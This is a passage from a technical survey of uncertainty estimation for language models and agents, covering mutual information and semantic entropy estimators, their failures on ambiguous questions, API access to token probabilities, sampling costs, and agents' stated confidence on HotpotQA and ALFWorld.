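Expected information gain is a nested average of this kind, so the middle row applies to an agent that simulates replies to a possible question. Planning the question after that may add another level of nesting. The rates assume that the function has bounded derivatives. A logarithm meets this condition only if the probabilities are bounded away from zero, but long texts have probabilities very close to zero.

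Estimation is again easier for short answers. Rainforth and colleagues show that the error shrinks at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate when the outer quantity can take only a few values, because one can estimate the inner average separately for each value and reuse it. If the answers have five possible meanings, this requires five ordinary averages. Balabanov and Linander's multiple-choice tests need no sampled answers.

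### Correcting for unseen meanings

Two methods from 2025 try to improve estimates from a small number of generations. Both were designed for semantic entropy, which has the same counting problem.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many meanings appear only once in a sample, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. Let $n$ be the number of answers, $k$ the number of distinct meanings and $f_1$ the number of meanings that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

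$$\hat S=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

In the earlier "kichwa" example, six answers meant "head", three "tail" and one "hand", so $\hat S=3\times10/9=3.33$. The ratio $C=k/\hat S$, here 0.9, is the estimated coverage of the sample. The corrected entropy reduces each observed frequency by this factor and gives more weight to meanings that a sample could easily have missed:

$$\hat H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{C\hat p_i\ln(C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-C\hat p_i)^n}.$$

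This raises the estimate for "kichwa" from 1.30 to 1.53 bits. The Good–Turing formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on a classifier's scores for how likely the answers in each pair are to imply each other. They use the larger estimate, or only the second when every answer has a different meaning.

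The quantity $1-f_1/n$ estimates the total probability of the meanings seen so far, not the fraction of all meanings that have been seen. The two are equal only if all meanings are about equally likely. $\hat S$ can be much too low when there are a few common meanings and many rare ones.

McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They compared estimates from ten answers with semantic entropy from 100 answers, which served as the true value. The correction reduced the mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45, and for Gemma-3-12B on BioASQ it fell from 1.79 to 0.69. A rare meaning that appears early can still inflate the estimate, as it did for three questions with Gemma-3.

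They then used AUROC to compare how well eleven scores detected wrong answers, and combined the pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth and the uncorrected version between seventh and eleventh, a useful gain because the correction needs no extra generations. But the estimated number of meanings, used alone as the score, ranked between first and fourth. Better entropy estimates evidently help detect errors, though entropy may not be the best quantity to estimate for that purpose.

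### Starting from a prior

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) treats the distribution over meanings as unknown and averages the entropy over all the distributions that fit the sample. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Here it has the same effect as adding half an observation of each possible meaning to the sample.

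The result depends heavily on how many meanings are possible. For the ten "kichwa" answers, the basic version of the method gives 1.26 bits if there are three possible meanings and 1.55 bits if there are five. Ciosek and colleagues therefore use 200 training questions to estimate how common each number of meanings is, and average over the possibilities.

An estimator can also use the model's probabilities. If a model generates "head" with probability 0.95, the meaning "head" has a probability of at least 0.95, because other wordings can only add to it. With two possible meanings, the entropy is at most 0.29 bits. A single answer can therefore be informative, whereas the standard estimate from one answer is always zero.

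The full method also decides how many answers to sample. It keeps sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so that difficult questions get more generations. (The published stopping rule has its inequality the wrong way round, but the explanation makes the intention clear.)

Ciosek and colleagues tested it on three models and four datasets, with 800 test questions for each combination. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers with a fixed number of generations per question, averaged over the 12 combinations.

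| Generations | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

With ten generations, the Bayesian estimate averages about 0.80. Its advantage is large for one or two generations and small for five. Ciosek and colleagues report that when the number of generations varied by question, the method needed 59% as many as standard semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten.

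Part of the advantage comes from the answer's probability, which discrete semantic entropy ignores. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of a single answer was a better score than the one-generation Bayesian estimate on three of the four datasets. The method also had training questions from the same dataset as the test questions. An agent facing unfamiliar tasks would have a less suitable prior.

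### From one entropy to the difference between two

Neither paper tests its method on mutual information, and Ciosek and colleagues explicitly leave epistemic uncertainty to later work. Mutual information is a difference between two entropies, and more accurate entropy estimates do not guarantee a more accurate difference, because the remaining errors may not cancel.

These errors may be too large to ignore. The smallest mean squared error that McCabe and colleagues report for their corrected estimate is 0.06, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24. An error of that size in only one of the two terms would exceed the 0.16 nats of bias in the earlier example. Averaging over five members reduces random errors but not those that all the members share.

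The correction can also increase the error. Suppose five identical models each give ten answers, and all 50 answers have unrelated meanings. The plug-in estimate of mutual information is 1.61 nats, when it should be zero. McCabe and colleagues' correction raises the average entropy of the individual models from 2.30 to 3.54 nats and the combined entropy from 3.91 to 6.15. The mutual information estimate, which is the difference between the two, rises to 2.62 nats, more than is possible with five models.

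The correction can also fail in the other direction. Suppose each member gives five meanings 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, in a different order, so that each meaning appears ten times in total. The plug-in estimate is 0.10 nats. Two meanings appear only once in each member's sample, so the correction raises that member's entropy. No meaning appears only once in the combined sample, so the correction leaves its entropy unchanged, and the estimate becomes −0.19 nats.

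The Bayesian approach is more likely to carry over, because one could average the mutual information itself over all the distributions that fit the answers. That requires a prior on how much the members disagree. With five members and five meanings, giving each member an independent Dirichlet prior implies about 0.4 nats of mutual information before anyone has sampled an answer, even though that choice may seem neutral.

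A simpler correction is to shuffle the answers. One pools the 50 answers, deals them at random into five groups of ten, and recomputes the plug-in estimate. The average over many shuffles shows how much apparent disagreement chance would produce, and one subtracts it from the original estimate. This takes no extra generations, and for the 50 unrelated answers it gives exactly zero. It subtracts too much when the members really disagree. If each is certain of a different answer, the plug-in estimate of 1.61 nats is already right, but the correction reduces it to 1.42. That error may be tolerable for a warning score, because the largest disagreements would still stand out.

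## Whether high mutual information means that the model lacks knowledge

With unlimited samples, we could eliminate the errors described in the previous section and measure exactly how much the versions of a model disagree. We still wouldn't know whether the disagreement reflects missing knowledge, because mutual information can be low when a learner knows almost nothing and high when its prediction is exactly right.

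### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Their main evidence is the pair of cases described earlier. A learner that knows nothing about a yes/no question, and so finds every probability of "yes" equally plausible, has a mutual information of only 0.279 bits. A learner that has narrowed the possibilities to "certainly yes" and "certainly no" has 1 bit, although it knows more.

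The first figure is low because it averages over many moderate hypotheses. A probability of 40% is only 0.029 bits from the 50/50 average, while a probability of 90% is 0.531 bits from it.

Wimmer and colleagues base the objection on a list of requirements for any measure of epistemic uncertainty. One is that the measure should be greatest when every probability is equally plausible, and another is that it should rise when the plausible probabilities spread further apart around the same average. These two requirements conflict, although each sounds reasonable. Replacing each of the ignorant learner's plausible probabilities $p$ with "certainly yes" a fraction $p$ of the time and "certainly no" otherwise keeps the average at 50% and makes the spread as wide as possible. The result is the even split between certain yes and certain no. Under the second requirement, this split must score higher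 than complete ignorance, which violates the first.

Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information violates the requirement about spread, but this seems mistaken. Total entropy depends only on the average prediction, and spreading the probabilities around a fixed average can only lower their average entropy, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, never falls. The paper's example also changes the average, from 70% to 50%, so it doesn't test spread alone. The objection therefore depends mostly on the idea that a uniform spread of probabilities should get the highest score.

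A further requirement, which mutual information does violate, is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when all the plausible probabilities move by the same amount. Two equally plausible models that predict "yes" with probabilities of 40% and 60% give a mutual information of 0.029 bits, while models that predict 80% and 100% give 0.108 bits. This difference is arguably justified, because a single "no" would rule out the 100% model, whereas telling 40% from 60% takes many answers. Those who prefer to keep the requirement can use the variance of the predicted probability, which is 0.01 in both cases. But variance still gives complete ignorance a lower score (0.083) than an even split between 0% and 100% (0.25).

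Specifying how many outcomes the learner will see resolves much of the dispute. Mutual information measures only what a single outcome would reveal about the right model. The ignorant learner has more to learn in total, but learns it more slowly. It would gain about 2.7 bits about the probability of "yes" from 100 independent outcomes, while for the split, outcomes after the first add nothing.

Wimmer and colleagues also looked for the problem in practice by training groups of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets. Mutual information was already low when the networks had seen little data and performed poorly. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell with more data in three of four cases, although more training data cannot make the images less ambiguous. The fourth case, which used a Laplace approximation, behaved much more as expected. This method draws plausible parameters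 from a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network. Some of the problem therefore comes from how researchers choose the versions of a model rather than from the formula.

### A forecast of what more data would do

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defends mutual information as a useful guide to which data to collect, because it is the expected information gain from one more answer. However, the paper objects to treating it as a direct measure of how far the model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, because it only estimates that quantity, sometimes poorly.

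The decomposition itself shows why. It can be written as

$$I(Y;\Theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\bar p)-H(p_\theta)\big],$$

which is the drop in entropy from the present prediction to the prediction of the right model, averaged over the models that might be right. For the ignorant learner, the present entropy is 1 bit. If the true probability is 50%, unlimited data would not reduce it at all. If the true probability is 90%, it would fall by 0.531 bits, and if the answer is always "yes", by the full 1 bit. The average over all the possibilities is 0.279 bits. That forecast is right on average if the learner's beliefs match how often each case occurs, but it can be far off for a particular question.

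Learning can also increase a model's uncertainty. A learner that gives heads a probability of 90% will become more uncertain about the next toss as it discovers that the coin is fair. Mutual information cannot represent such an increase, because it is never negative.

The paper tested both interpretations on very simple models, for which exact calculation is possible and unlimited data would certainly reveal the true distribution. With few observations, mutual information was a coarse estimate of the long-run drop in entropy, because the models simulated future data from distributions that were still wrong. Mutual information was closer to the information that one more real observation would provide about the parameters.

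This helps explain why mutual information worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label, even though total entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run drop. Choosing the next example requires knowing only how much the model will learn from it, so the short-run quantity is enough. Warning a user about an answer requires more information, because the user wants to know whether a well-informed model would answer differently.

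The paper proposes replacing the two-way split with a calculation that starts from a decision. Uncertainty is then the loss that the learner expects from its best available action. If the learner must state a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, this uncertainty is entropy. If it must state a number, and its loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is variance. The right measure therefore depends on the decision, and it is not always entropy.

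### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

Mutual information also depends on the size of the models. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends it as a measure of how much the models would learn from more data, but shows that the disagreement between them can vanish even when they have learned nothing.

The argument starts with groups of models. Train many networks, divide them into groups, let each group average its predictions, and treat the groups as the members of an ensemble. Larger groups have more similar averages, so the disagreement between them tends to zero. The chain rule shows where it goes:

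$$I(Y;\text{network})=I(Y;\text{group})+I(Y;\text{network}\mid\text{group}).$$

Someone who sees only the group averages can measure the first term on the right. The disagreement inside each group becomes part of that group's spread, which counts as aleatoric in the decomposition.

In the earlier example of a large population of models, half predict 90/10 and half predict 10/90, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If each ensemble member instead averages the predictions of ten randomly chosen models, the mutual information falls to about 0.05 bits. The total entropy is still 1 bit, so about 0.95 bits now look irreducible, although the knowledge that would resolve the question has not changed.

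Kirsch hypothesizes that a very wide network does something similar internally, because its layers average over many units that behave like separate models. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks of different widths on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the networks got wider, their mutual information fell while their accuracy stayed about the same. Mutual information fell both on ordinary digits and on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data.

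However, the wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, so the ranking by mutual information remained useful even though the values had become smaller everywhere. But when Kirsch arranged 24 networks trained on photographs into explicit groups, mutual information got gradually worse, as the groups grew, at distinguishing pictures of house numbers from photographs like those in the training data.

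Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single wide network by learning ten masks, each of which switched off some of the network's weights. Training rewarded the masks for classifying the digits correctly and for differing from each other. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis, but rewarding the masks for differing may have created disagreement that the original network didn't contain. A version for large pre-trained image classifiers, which needs no masks, gave mixed results, and Kirsch says that the experiments do not prove the mechanism.

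None of the experiments used language models. If the effect carries over to them, mutual information of 0.1 bits from a large model could reflect as much missing knowledge as 0.5 bits from a small one. A threshold tuned on one model could then fail on its larger successor.

### Agreement on a falsehood

Models can also agree because they all learned the same mistake. If five models trained on the same text learned the same misconception, each confidently gives the same wrong answer and their mutual information is zero. Mutual information is computed only from the models' predictions, so it can't show that the shared answer is false. Johnson and colleagues' image experiment, described earlier, showed a milder version, in which the ensemble's error almost tripled while its disagreement stayed the same. Semantic entropy also misses mistakes that one model repeats in every sample. *Why Don't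 You Know?*, following Tan and colleagues (2025), calls these "self-consistent errors".

A Bayesian can reply that zero is the correct value, because if every model that fits the training data gives the same answer, more data of the same kind will not change it. This reply is consistent, but it defines "missing knowledge" relative to one source of data, and a user who receives the false answer would still want a warning. Models trained on different data would be more likely to disagree, though they may also have learned the misconception if it is widespread.

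### Questions with several right answers

The opposite failure is a high score for a model that isn't missing knowledge, and it is most likely when a question has several right answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) analyze this case theoretically and then test it in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They define epistemic uncertainty as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is the model's prediction and $p^*$ is the true distribution over answers. Bakman and colleagues use the same formula but define $p^*$ differently.

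If a question has one right answer $y^*$, the epistemic uncertainty is $-\log_2 p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot assign much of it to the right answer. With two possible answers and an entropy of 1 bit, the right answer has a probability of one half, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.469 bits, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.9, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.15 bits.

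Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove that this must be rare if the model does well on average. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, that a model's average loss (the average of $-\ln p(y^*)$) is 0.2 nats, and that it assigns one answer a probability of at least 90% on four fifths of the questions. The loss on each confident mistake is at least $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, so such mistakes can make up at most 8.7% of all questions, or about 11% of the confident answers.

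Both results extend to ensembles. Mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, so a high value implies high entropy and therefore high epistemic uncertainty. If the members are accurate on average, each is nearly certain of the right answer, and mutual information is close to total entropy. This explains why so many scores work on trivia questions, and why the choice among them makes little difference.

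When a question has several right answers, the guarantees no longer hold. A 50/50 prediction has zero epistemic uncertainty if the truth is also 50/50, as with a fair coin, and 1 bit if only one answer is right, as with "kichwa". Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that for any prediction over $K$ answers, there is a true distribution that makes the epistemic uncertainty zero and another that makes it at least $\log K$.

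This result applies to every score that depends only on the probabilities of the meaning clusters, such as semantic entropy, the number of clusters or the probability of the largest one. Grouping a model's outputs better would make these scores more accurate measures of how widely the outputs spread, but the spread does not determine how much the model knows.

An ensemble also shows how its members' predictions differ, but Tomov and colleagues show that this can mislead too. Suppose each member is certain of a different answer, and all the answers are in fact equally likely. Mutual information is then at its maximum, even though the average prediction is exactly right. This example is somewhat artificial, because no member's prediction is close to the true distribution. The ignorant learner is a more natural example. If the coin happens to be fair, the learner's 50/50 prediction has no error,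 yet its mutual information is 0.279 bits.

In that case the learner's prediction is right, but the learner is still uncertain about it. Tomov and colleagues' definition measures the prediction's actual error, while mutual information measures its expected error. Mutual information is the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p)$ over the plausible models, which is exactly the error the learner should expect if one of those models is the truth. A mismatch on one question therefore doesn't refute mutual information. It would be more serious if mutual information failed to rank many questions in roughly the right order.

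### A test with known answer distributions

To test the ranking, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^*$. They started from two question sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often each correct answer appears with the question's keywords in the English Wikipedia. A language model checked whether the passages stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The procedure produced 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from another large collection of text gave similar distributions.

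They tested six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. To compute mutual information, they treated the three different models as an ensemble. They measured concordance, the chance that a score ranks two questions in the same order as their epistemic uncertainty does. As with AUROC, a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range over the six models and uses TriviaQA to represent questions with one answer.

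| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Probe on hidden states (small network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

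Mutual information did very well on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA. Iterative prompting also did badly, although its inventors designed it for questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random, which is accurate for MAQA but understates some of the AmbigQA results.

TriviaQA differs from the other two sets in more than ambiguity, so the comparison alone would not prove the point. But concordance also fell steadily as the entropy of $p^*$ rose, and for the most ambiguous questions several scores ranked the questions backwards. This makes sense because, when many answers are right, a model that puts most of its probability on one answer has a large error but lower entropy than a model that matches the true distribution.

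On MAQA, the problem was worse for larger models. For Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 with 27 billion, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know the answers and give widely varying guesses, so entropy still indicates ignorance. Larger models know more, and their remaining variation has other causes.

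The test's main weakness is that it defines the truth as a specific distribution of answers. Someone who asks for a princess in *Frozen* doesn't need to hear "Elsa" exactly 67% of the time. A model that always says "Elsa" is always right, but the paper's procedure gives it an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.87 nats. A model that says "Elsa", "Anna" and a wrong name equally often gets only 0.47 nats, so it appears to know more than the first model even though a third of its answers are wrong.

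This matters for the results because, as Tomov and colleagues report, instruction-tuned models give a single answer to most of the questions. They also concede that nobody has shown that language models would approach the frequencies in their training text with unlimited data. The experiment establishes that these scores do not track the distance between a model's answers and text frequencies, but it is weaker evidence that the scores fail to track facts the model lacks. The theoretical result holds however one estimates $p^*$.

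### Predicting errors is a different test

Most experiments on language models test whether a score predicts wrong answers. This is weaker evidence that the score measures missing knowledge (see the discussion of AUROC), because a model that knows a coin is fair will still guess the next toss wrongly half the time.

The average prediction is a more natural quantity for predicting errors than mutual information. If a question has one right answer and the posterior is sound, the chance that an answer $y$ is right is its average probability $\bar p(y)$, however much the plausible models disagree. In the table of two models at the start, the top three rows all have a 50% chance of error, but their mutual information is 0, 1 and 0.531 bits. The disagreement can improve error prediction only if the average prediction is unreliable. This may be why separating out the epistemic part helped so little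 in the experiments on mathematics problems.

Nor does a score have to predict errors merely because it measures spread accurately. Imagine a model that gives the same answer every time to half of its questions, and splits evenly between the right answer and a wrong one on the rest. Entropy separates the two halves perfectly. If half of the consistent answers are misconceptions, however, answers in both halves are right 50% of the time, and the entropy contains no information about correctness:

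$$I(\text{score};\text{correctness})=0.$$

If 60% of the consistent answers are right, the mutual information between score and correctness is 0.007 bits, compared with 0.993 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Such a model would have a very high average loss, so this example does not contradict Tomov and colleagues' guarantee. But a good AUROC therefore depends partly on how rarely the model is confidently wrong, which the score cannot measure.

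*Why Don't You Know?* used the same three instruction-tuned models and also built its questions from MAQA, so the two tests can be compared on similar material. GPT-5 rewrote each question in three ways, and human annotators checked the results, which gave 539 sets of three questions. One version had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers (for example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one left out necessary information. The paper measured error prediction with the same kind of rejection ratio that Bakman and colleagues used, on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect).

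The table shows how semantic entropy did in each test. The two measures have different scales, so only the change within each test is comparable.

| Model | Errors, one answer | Errors, several answers | Concordance, one answer | Concordance, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

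For two of the three models, semantic entropy predicted errors about as well when a question had several right answers as when it had one, although its concordance with epistemic uncertainty in Tomov and colleagues' test had fallen almost to chance. These results are compatible because a model that doesn't know the factions in the English Civil War will probably give more varied answers than one that alternates between the two correct ones. That difference is enough to catch some errors, but it doesn't measure how closely the model matches the true distribution.

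Vague questions lowered the ratio for semantic entropy more. When *Why Don't You Know?* mixed them with the single-answer questions, the ratio fell to 0.529, 0.432 and 0.391. The test counted a response to a vague question as an error unless the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, probably in part because they were prompted to provide only the answer.

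If ambiguity distorts the scores, a separate estimate of ambiguity should help. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with six uncertainty scores. They found that error rates rose clearly with uncertainty on unambiguous questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones. They therefore trained two error predictors, $E_u$ for unambiguous questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones, and combined them according to the estimated probability $\hat a$ that the question $x$ is ambiguous:

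$$\hat c=(1-\hat a)\,E_u(x)+\hat a\,E_a(x).$$

They report improvements of more than 10 points for individual scores, on a 100-point version of the same ratio. This supports the view that one number is not enough for both kinds of question. But some of the gain could arise because ambiguous questions have a different error rate, in which case the label would help whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

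Staliūnaitė and colleagues' attempts to detect ambiguity also fit the theoretical result about spread. On AmbigQA, the six uncertainty scores distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with AUROCs of only 0.54 or 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B. Hidden states reached 0.71 and 0.73, so they contain some information about ambiguity that the model's answers do not show. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, the usual test set for questions with one answer, are ambiguous.

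A more direct way to test whether a model lacks knowledge would be to supply the knowledge and measure how the model's uncertainty changes. Kossen and colleagues did this for semantic entropy, which fell sharply when they gave a model passages containing the answers. The corresponding test for mutual information would compare the predicted drop in uncertainty with the actual drop after the model receives the relevant facts. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* made that comparison for models simple enough to solve exactly, but the language-model experiments described so far did not.

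## What the estimates cost in an agent, and whether they improve its decisions

An uncertainty score can be useful to an agent without measuring missing knowledge exactly. But it has to improve decisions enough, compared with a signal that needs fewer resources, to justify the extra computation, access to the model, and time from someone who understands the method.

### What each kind of estimator needs

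The table gives the requirements for one decision, using the settings of the experiments described earlier except where noted in the row. The number of generations includes the one the agent acts on.

| Estimator | Generations | Extra scoring passes | Training | Access | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of the model, ten answers each | 50 | 200 | Five models or LoRA corrections | Weights | Choosing the versions, correcting bias |
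| Noisy copies of the weights | 1 | 2 or more | None | Weights | Choosing the noise |
| Small draft models | 1 | 6, by small models | The drafts | Weights | Training one model to imitate another |
| Iterative prompting | About 10 | 0 | None | Token probabilities | Judging sameness, ruling out copying |
| Clarified questions | Up to 100 | 0 | None | Text | Writing clarifications, judging sameness |
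| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0 | None | Text | Judging sameness |
| UProp | 100 | 0 | None | Text, and an environment that can be reset | Comparing actions |
| Probe on hidden states | 1 | 0 | A small classifier | Hidden states | Collecting representative examples |
| Token probability or entropy | 1 | 0 | None | Token probabilities | Correcting for length |
| P(True) without samples | 1 | 1 | None | Token probabilities | Wording the question |
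| Stated confidence | 1 | 0 | None | Text | Checking calibration |

Choosing what to vary takes the most understanding, because a poor choice still produces a plausible number. For example, five LoRA adapters trained on general trivia would be of little use for judging whether an agent understands a company's billing rules.

Judging whether two actions are the same takes knowledge of the task, and correcting the bias of small samples takes some statistics.

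Whichever score the developer chooses, setting a threshold for acting on it requires runs labelled as successes or failures. Suppose a developer has 40 successful runs and wants warnings on at most 10% of successful runs. The threshold then goes just below the fourth-highest score. With so few runs, however, the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 3% to 20%.

### Which hosted models return token probabilities

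Developers who use a model through a provider's API often cannot get token probabilities. In an OpenAI developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, a contributor quotes the company's rule that GPT-5.2 supports token probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none". Reasoning effort controls how many tokens the model generates to work through a problem before it responds. "None" is the default, according to *Using GPT-5.2*, but a developer who turns reasoning on to make an agent more capable loses the probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, which covers a newer family of models, also lists "none" as a setting but doesn't mention token probabilities, so developers have to test whether the same rule applies.

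In another forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that the list of probabilities comes back empty when the model has to follow a fixed output format. Agents often use such formats so that other programs can read their output.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. In a September 2025 version of the page, the interface ignores requests for token probabilities and returns exactly one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. A user of Google's developer forum reports in *Get logprobs at output token level* that the Gemini interface rejected requests for token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model is older, so the report is only weak evidence about Google's current ones.

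Even where probabilities are available, the OpenAI setting in these reports returns them only for the model's own output, but the full ensemble calculation also needs each member's probability for the other members' answers. A developer using a hosted reasoning model will probably have to rely on stated confidence or a sampling method that needs only text. The other estimators are mainly options for developers who run open models themselves.

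### A budget for 20 steps

An agent normally rereads its whole history before each action. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a Gemma-4-31B agent that writes code to operate simulated phone apps processed about 7,500 tokens per step. At that rate, a 20-step run takes 150,000 tokens. Sampling ten actions at every step takes 1.5 million tokens, and doing this in ten separate runs, as UProp does, takes 15 million.

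These figures overstate the difference in price, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. With prompt caching, the provider stores its intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. Ten samples at one step have identical prompts, and each step's prompt begins with the previous step's prompt, so most of the input is repeated text.

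In October 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* listed the company's most capable model at $10 per million tokens of new input, $12.50 for new input also stored in the cache, $1 for input read from the cache, and $50 for output. The table applies these prices to a prompt that starts at 2,750 tokens and grows by 500 per step, averaging 7,500 over 20 steps. It assumes that the agent writes 150 tokens per step and that every request reads the earlier text from the cache.

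| | Tokens read | Input without caching | Input with caching | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 150,000 | $1.50 | $0.29 | $0.15 |
| Ten samples per step | 1.5 million | $15.00 | $1.64 | $1.50 |
| Ten such runs | 15 million | $150.00 | $16.41 | $15.00 |

With caching, taking ten samples per step raises the total from $0.44 to $3.14, which is about seven times as much rather than ten. Caching doesn't reduce the price of output. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each step and the provider bills them as output, the totals in the three rows rise by $1, $10 and $100, and taking ten samples per step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary run. Caching may also be unavailable. Anthropic supports it in its own software development kits but not in its OpenAI-compatible interface.

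Without reasoning tokens, ten samples per step add $2.70 to each run. If they prevent one failure in every 50 runs, they pay for themselves only when a failure costs at least $135. They would therefore be worth buying for an agent that handles large payments, but not for one that looks up recipes.

Even when the budget covers ten complete runs, an agent can't always repeat a run under the same conditions. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment instead of measuring the same event again, since the second run starts with the message already sent or the file already deleted. Complete runs can therefore be repeated only when the actions are harmless, or in a copy of the environment that can be reset, as the benchmarks allow. A live agent can still propose ten actions at each step and carry out only one, as UProp does within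 a run.

### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues had an agent estimate, at every step, the probability that it would eventually succeed. Asking for stated confidence in this way takes less compute than sampling. They compared these estimates with a simpler baseline that predicted success from the step number alone, using a formula fitted to other runs.

They tested two models on 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question, and two on ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, with at most 50 steps. The table gives the AUROC for three of the models, calculated with each step as a separate prediction.

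| Model | Task | Success rate | Stated confidence | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the difference for Qwen2.5-32B was too small to be reliable. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 71.7% of the same questions, and its stated confidence ranked its runs clearly better than the step number did. The step number did no better than guessing there (AUROC 0.495) because the runs were short and similar in length. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs much better than stated confidence did for both models. Llama's stated confidence was worse than guessing, so a developer who relied on it would have tended to trust the wrong runs.

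The step number does well on ALFWorld because successful agents finish early and failing ones keep going. But it is the same for any two agents at step 20, so an operator can't use it to decide which one to help. Its high AUROC comes entirely from comparing different steps. It is still a useful baseline for any score that tends to rise during a run.

All four models also became more overconfident as their runs went on. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's average estimate went from 12 percentage points below its success rate in the first ten steps to 42 points above it in the last ten. Llama's estimates went from 30 points too high early on to 83 at the end. Gemini's went from 25 points too high to 61, although the late figure comes from only 13 predictions.

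The models' confidence was still high when they made their first error. ALFWorld includes a program that calculates how many steps remain to the goal, and Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it increased that number. The first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama. Average confidence in the action at that step was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. The models got back to where they had been in about 60% of these runs, but completed the task in only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama) of them, because they had used up too many steps.

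On HotpotQA, recalibrating stated confidence with 25 labelled runs usually brought the probabilities closer to the actual success rate, and 200 runs almost always did, but the ranking did not improve. A low calibration error can also be misleading. For Llama on ALFWorld, recalibration reduced the error to almost zero by giving nearly every step the same prediction, about 11%. That matches the average success rate across all steps but does not help identify which runs will fail.

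### Whether the scores pick useful moments to intervene

Even if a score identifies a failing run, someone still has to decide when to step in, and stepping in may not help. Li and colleagues tested this with two open-weight models released in 2026, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and AppWorld (the simulated phone apps mentioned above).

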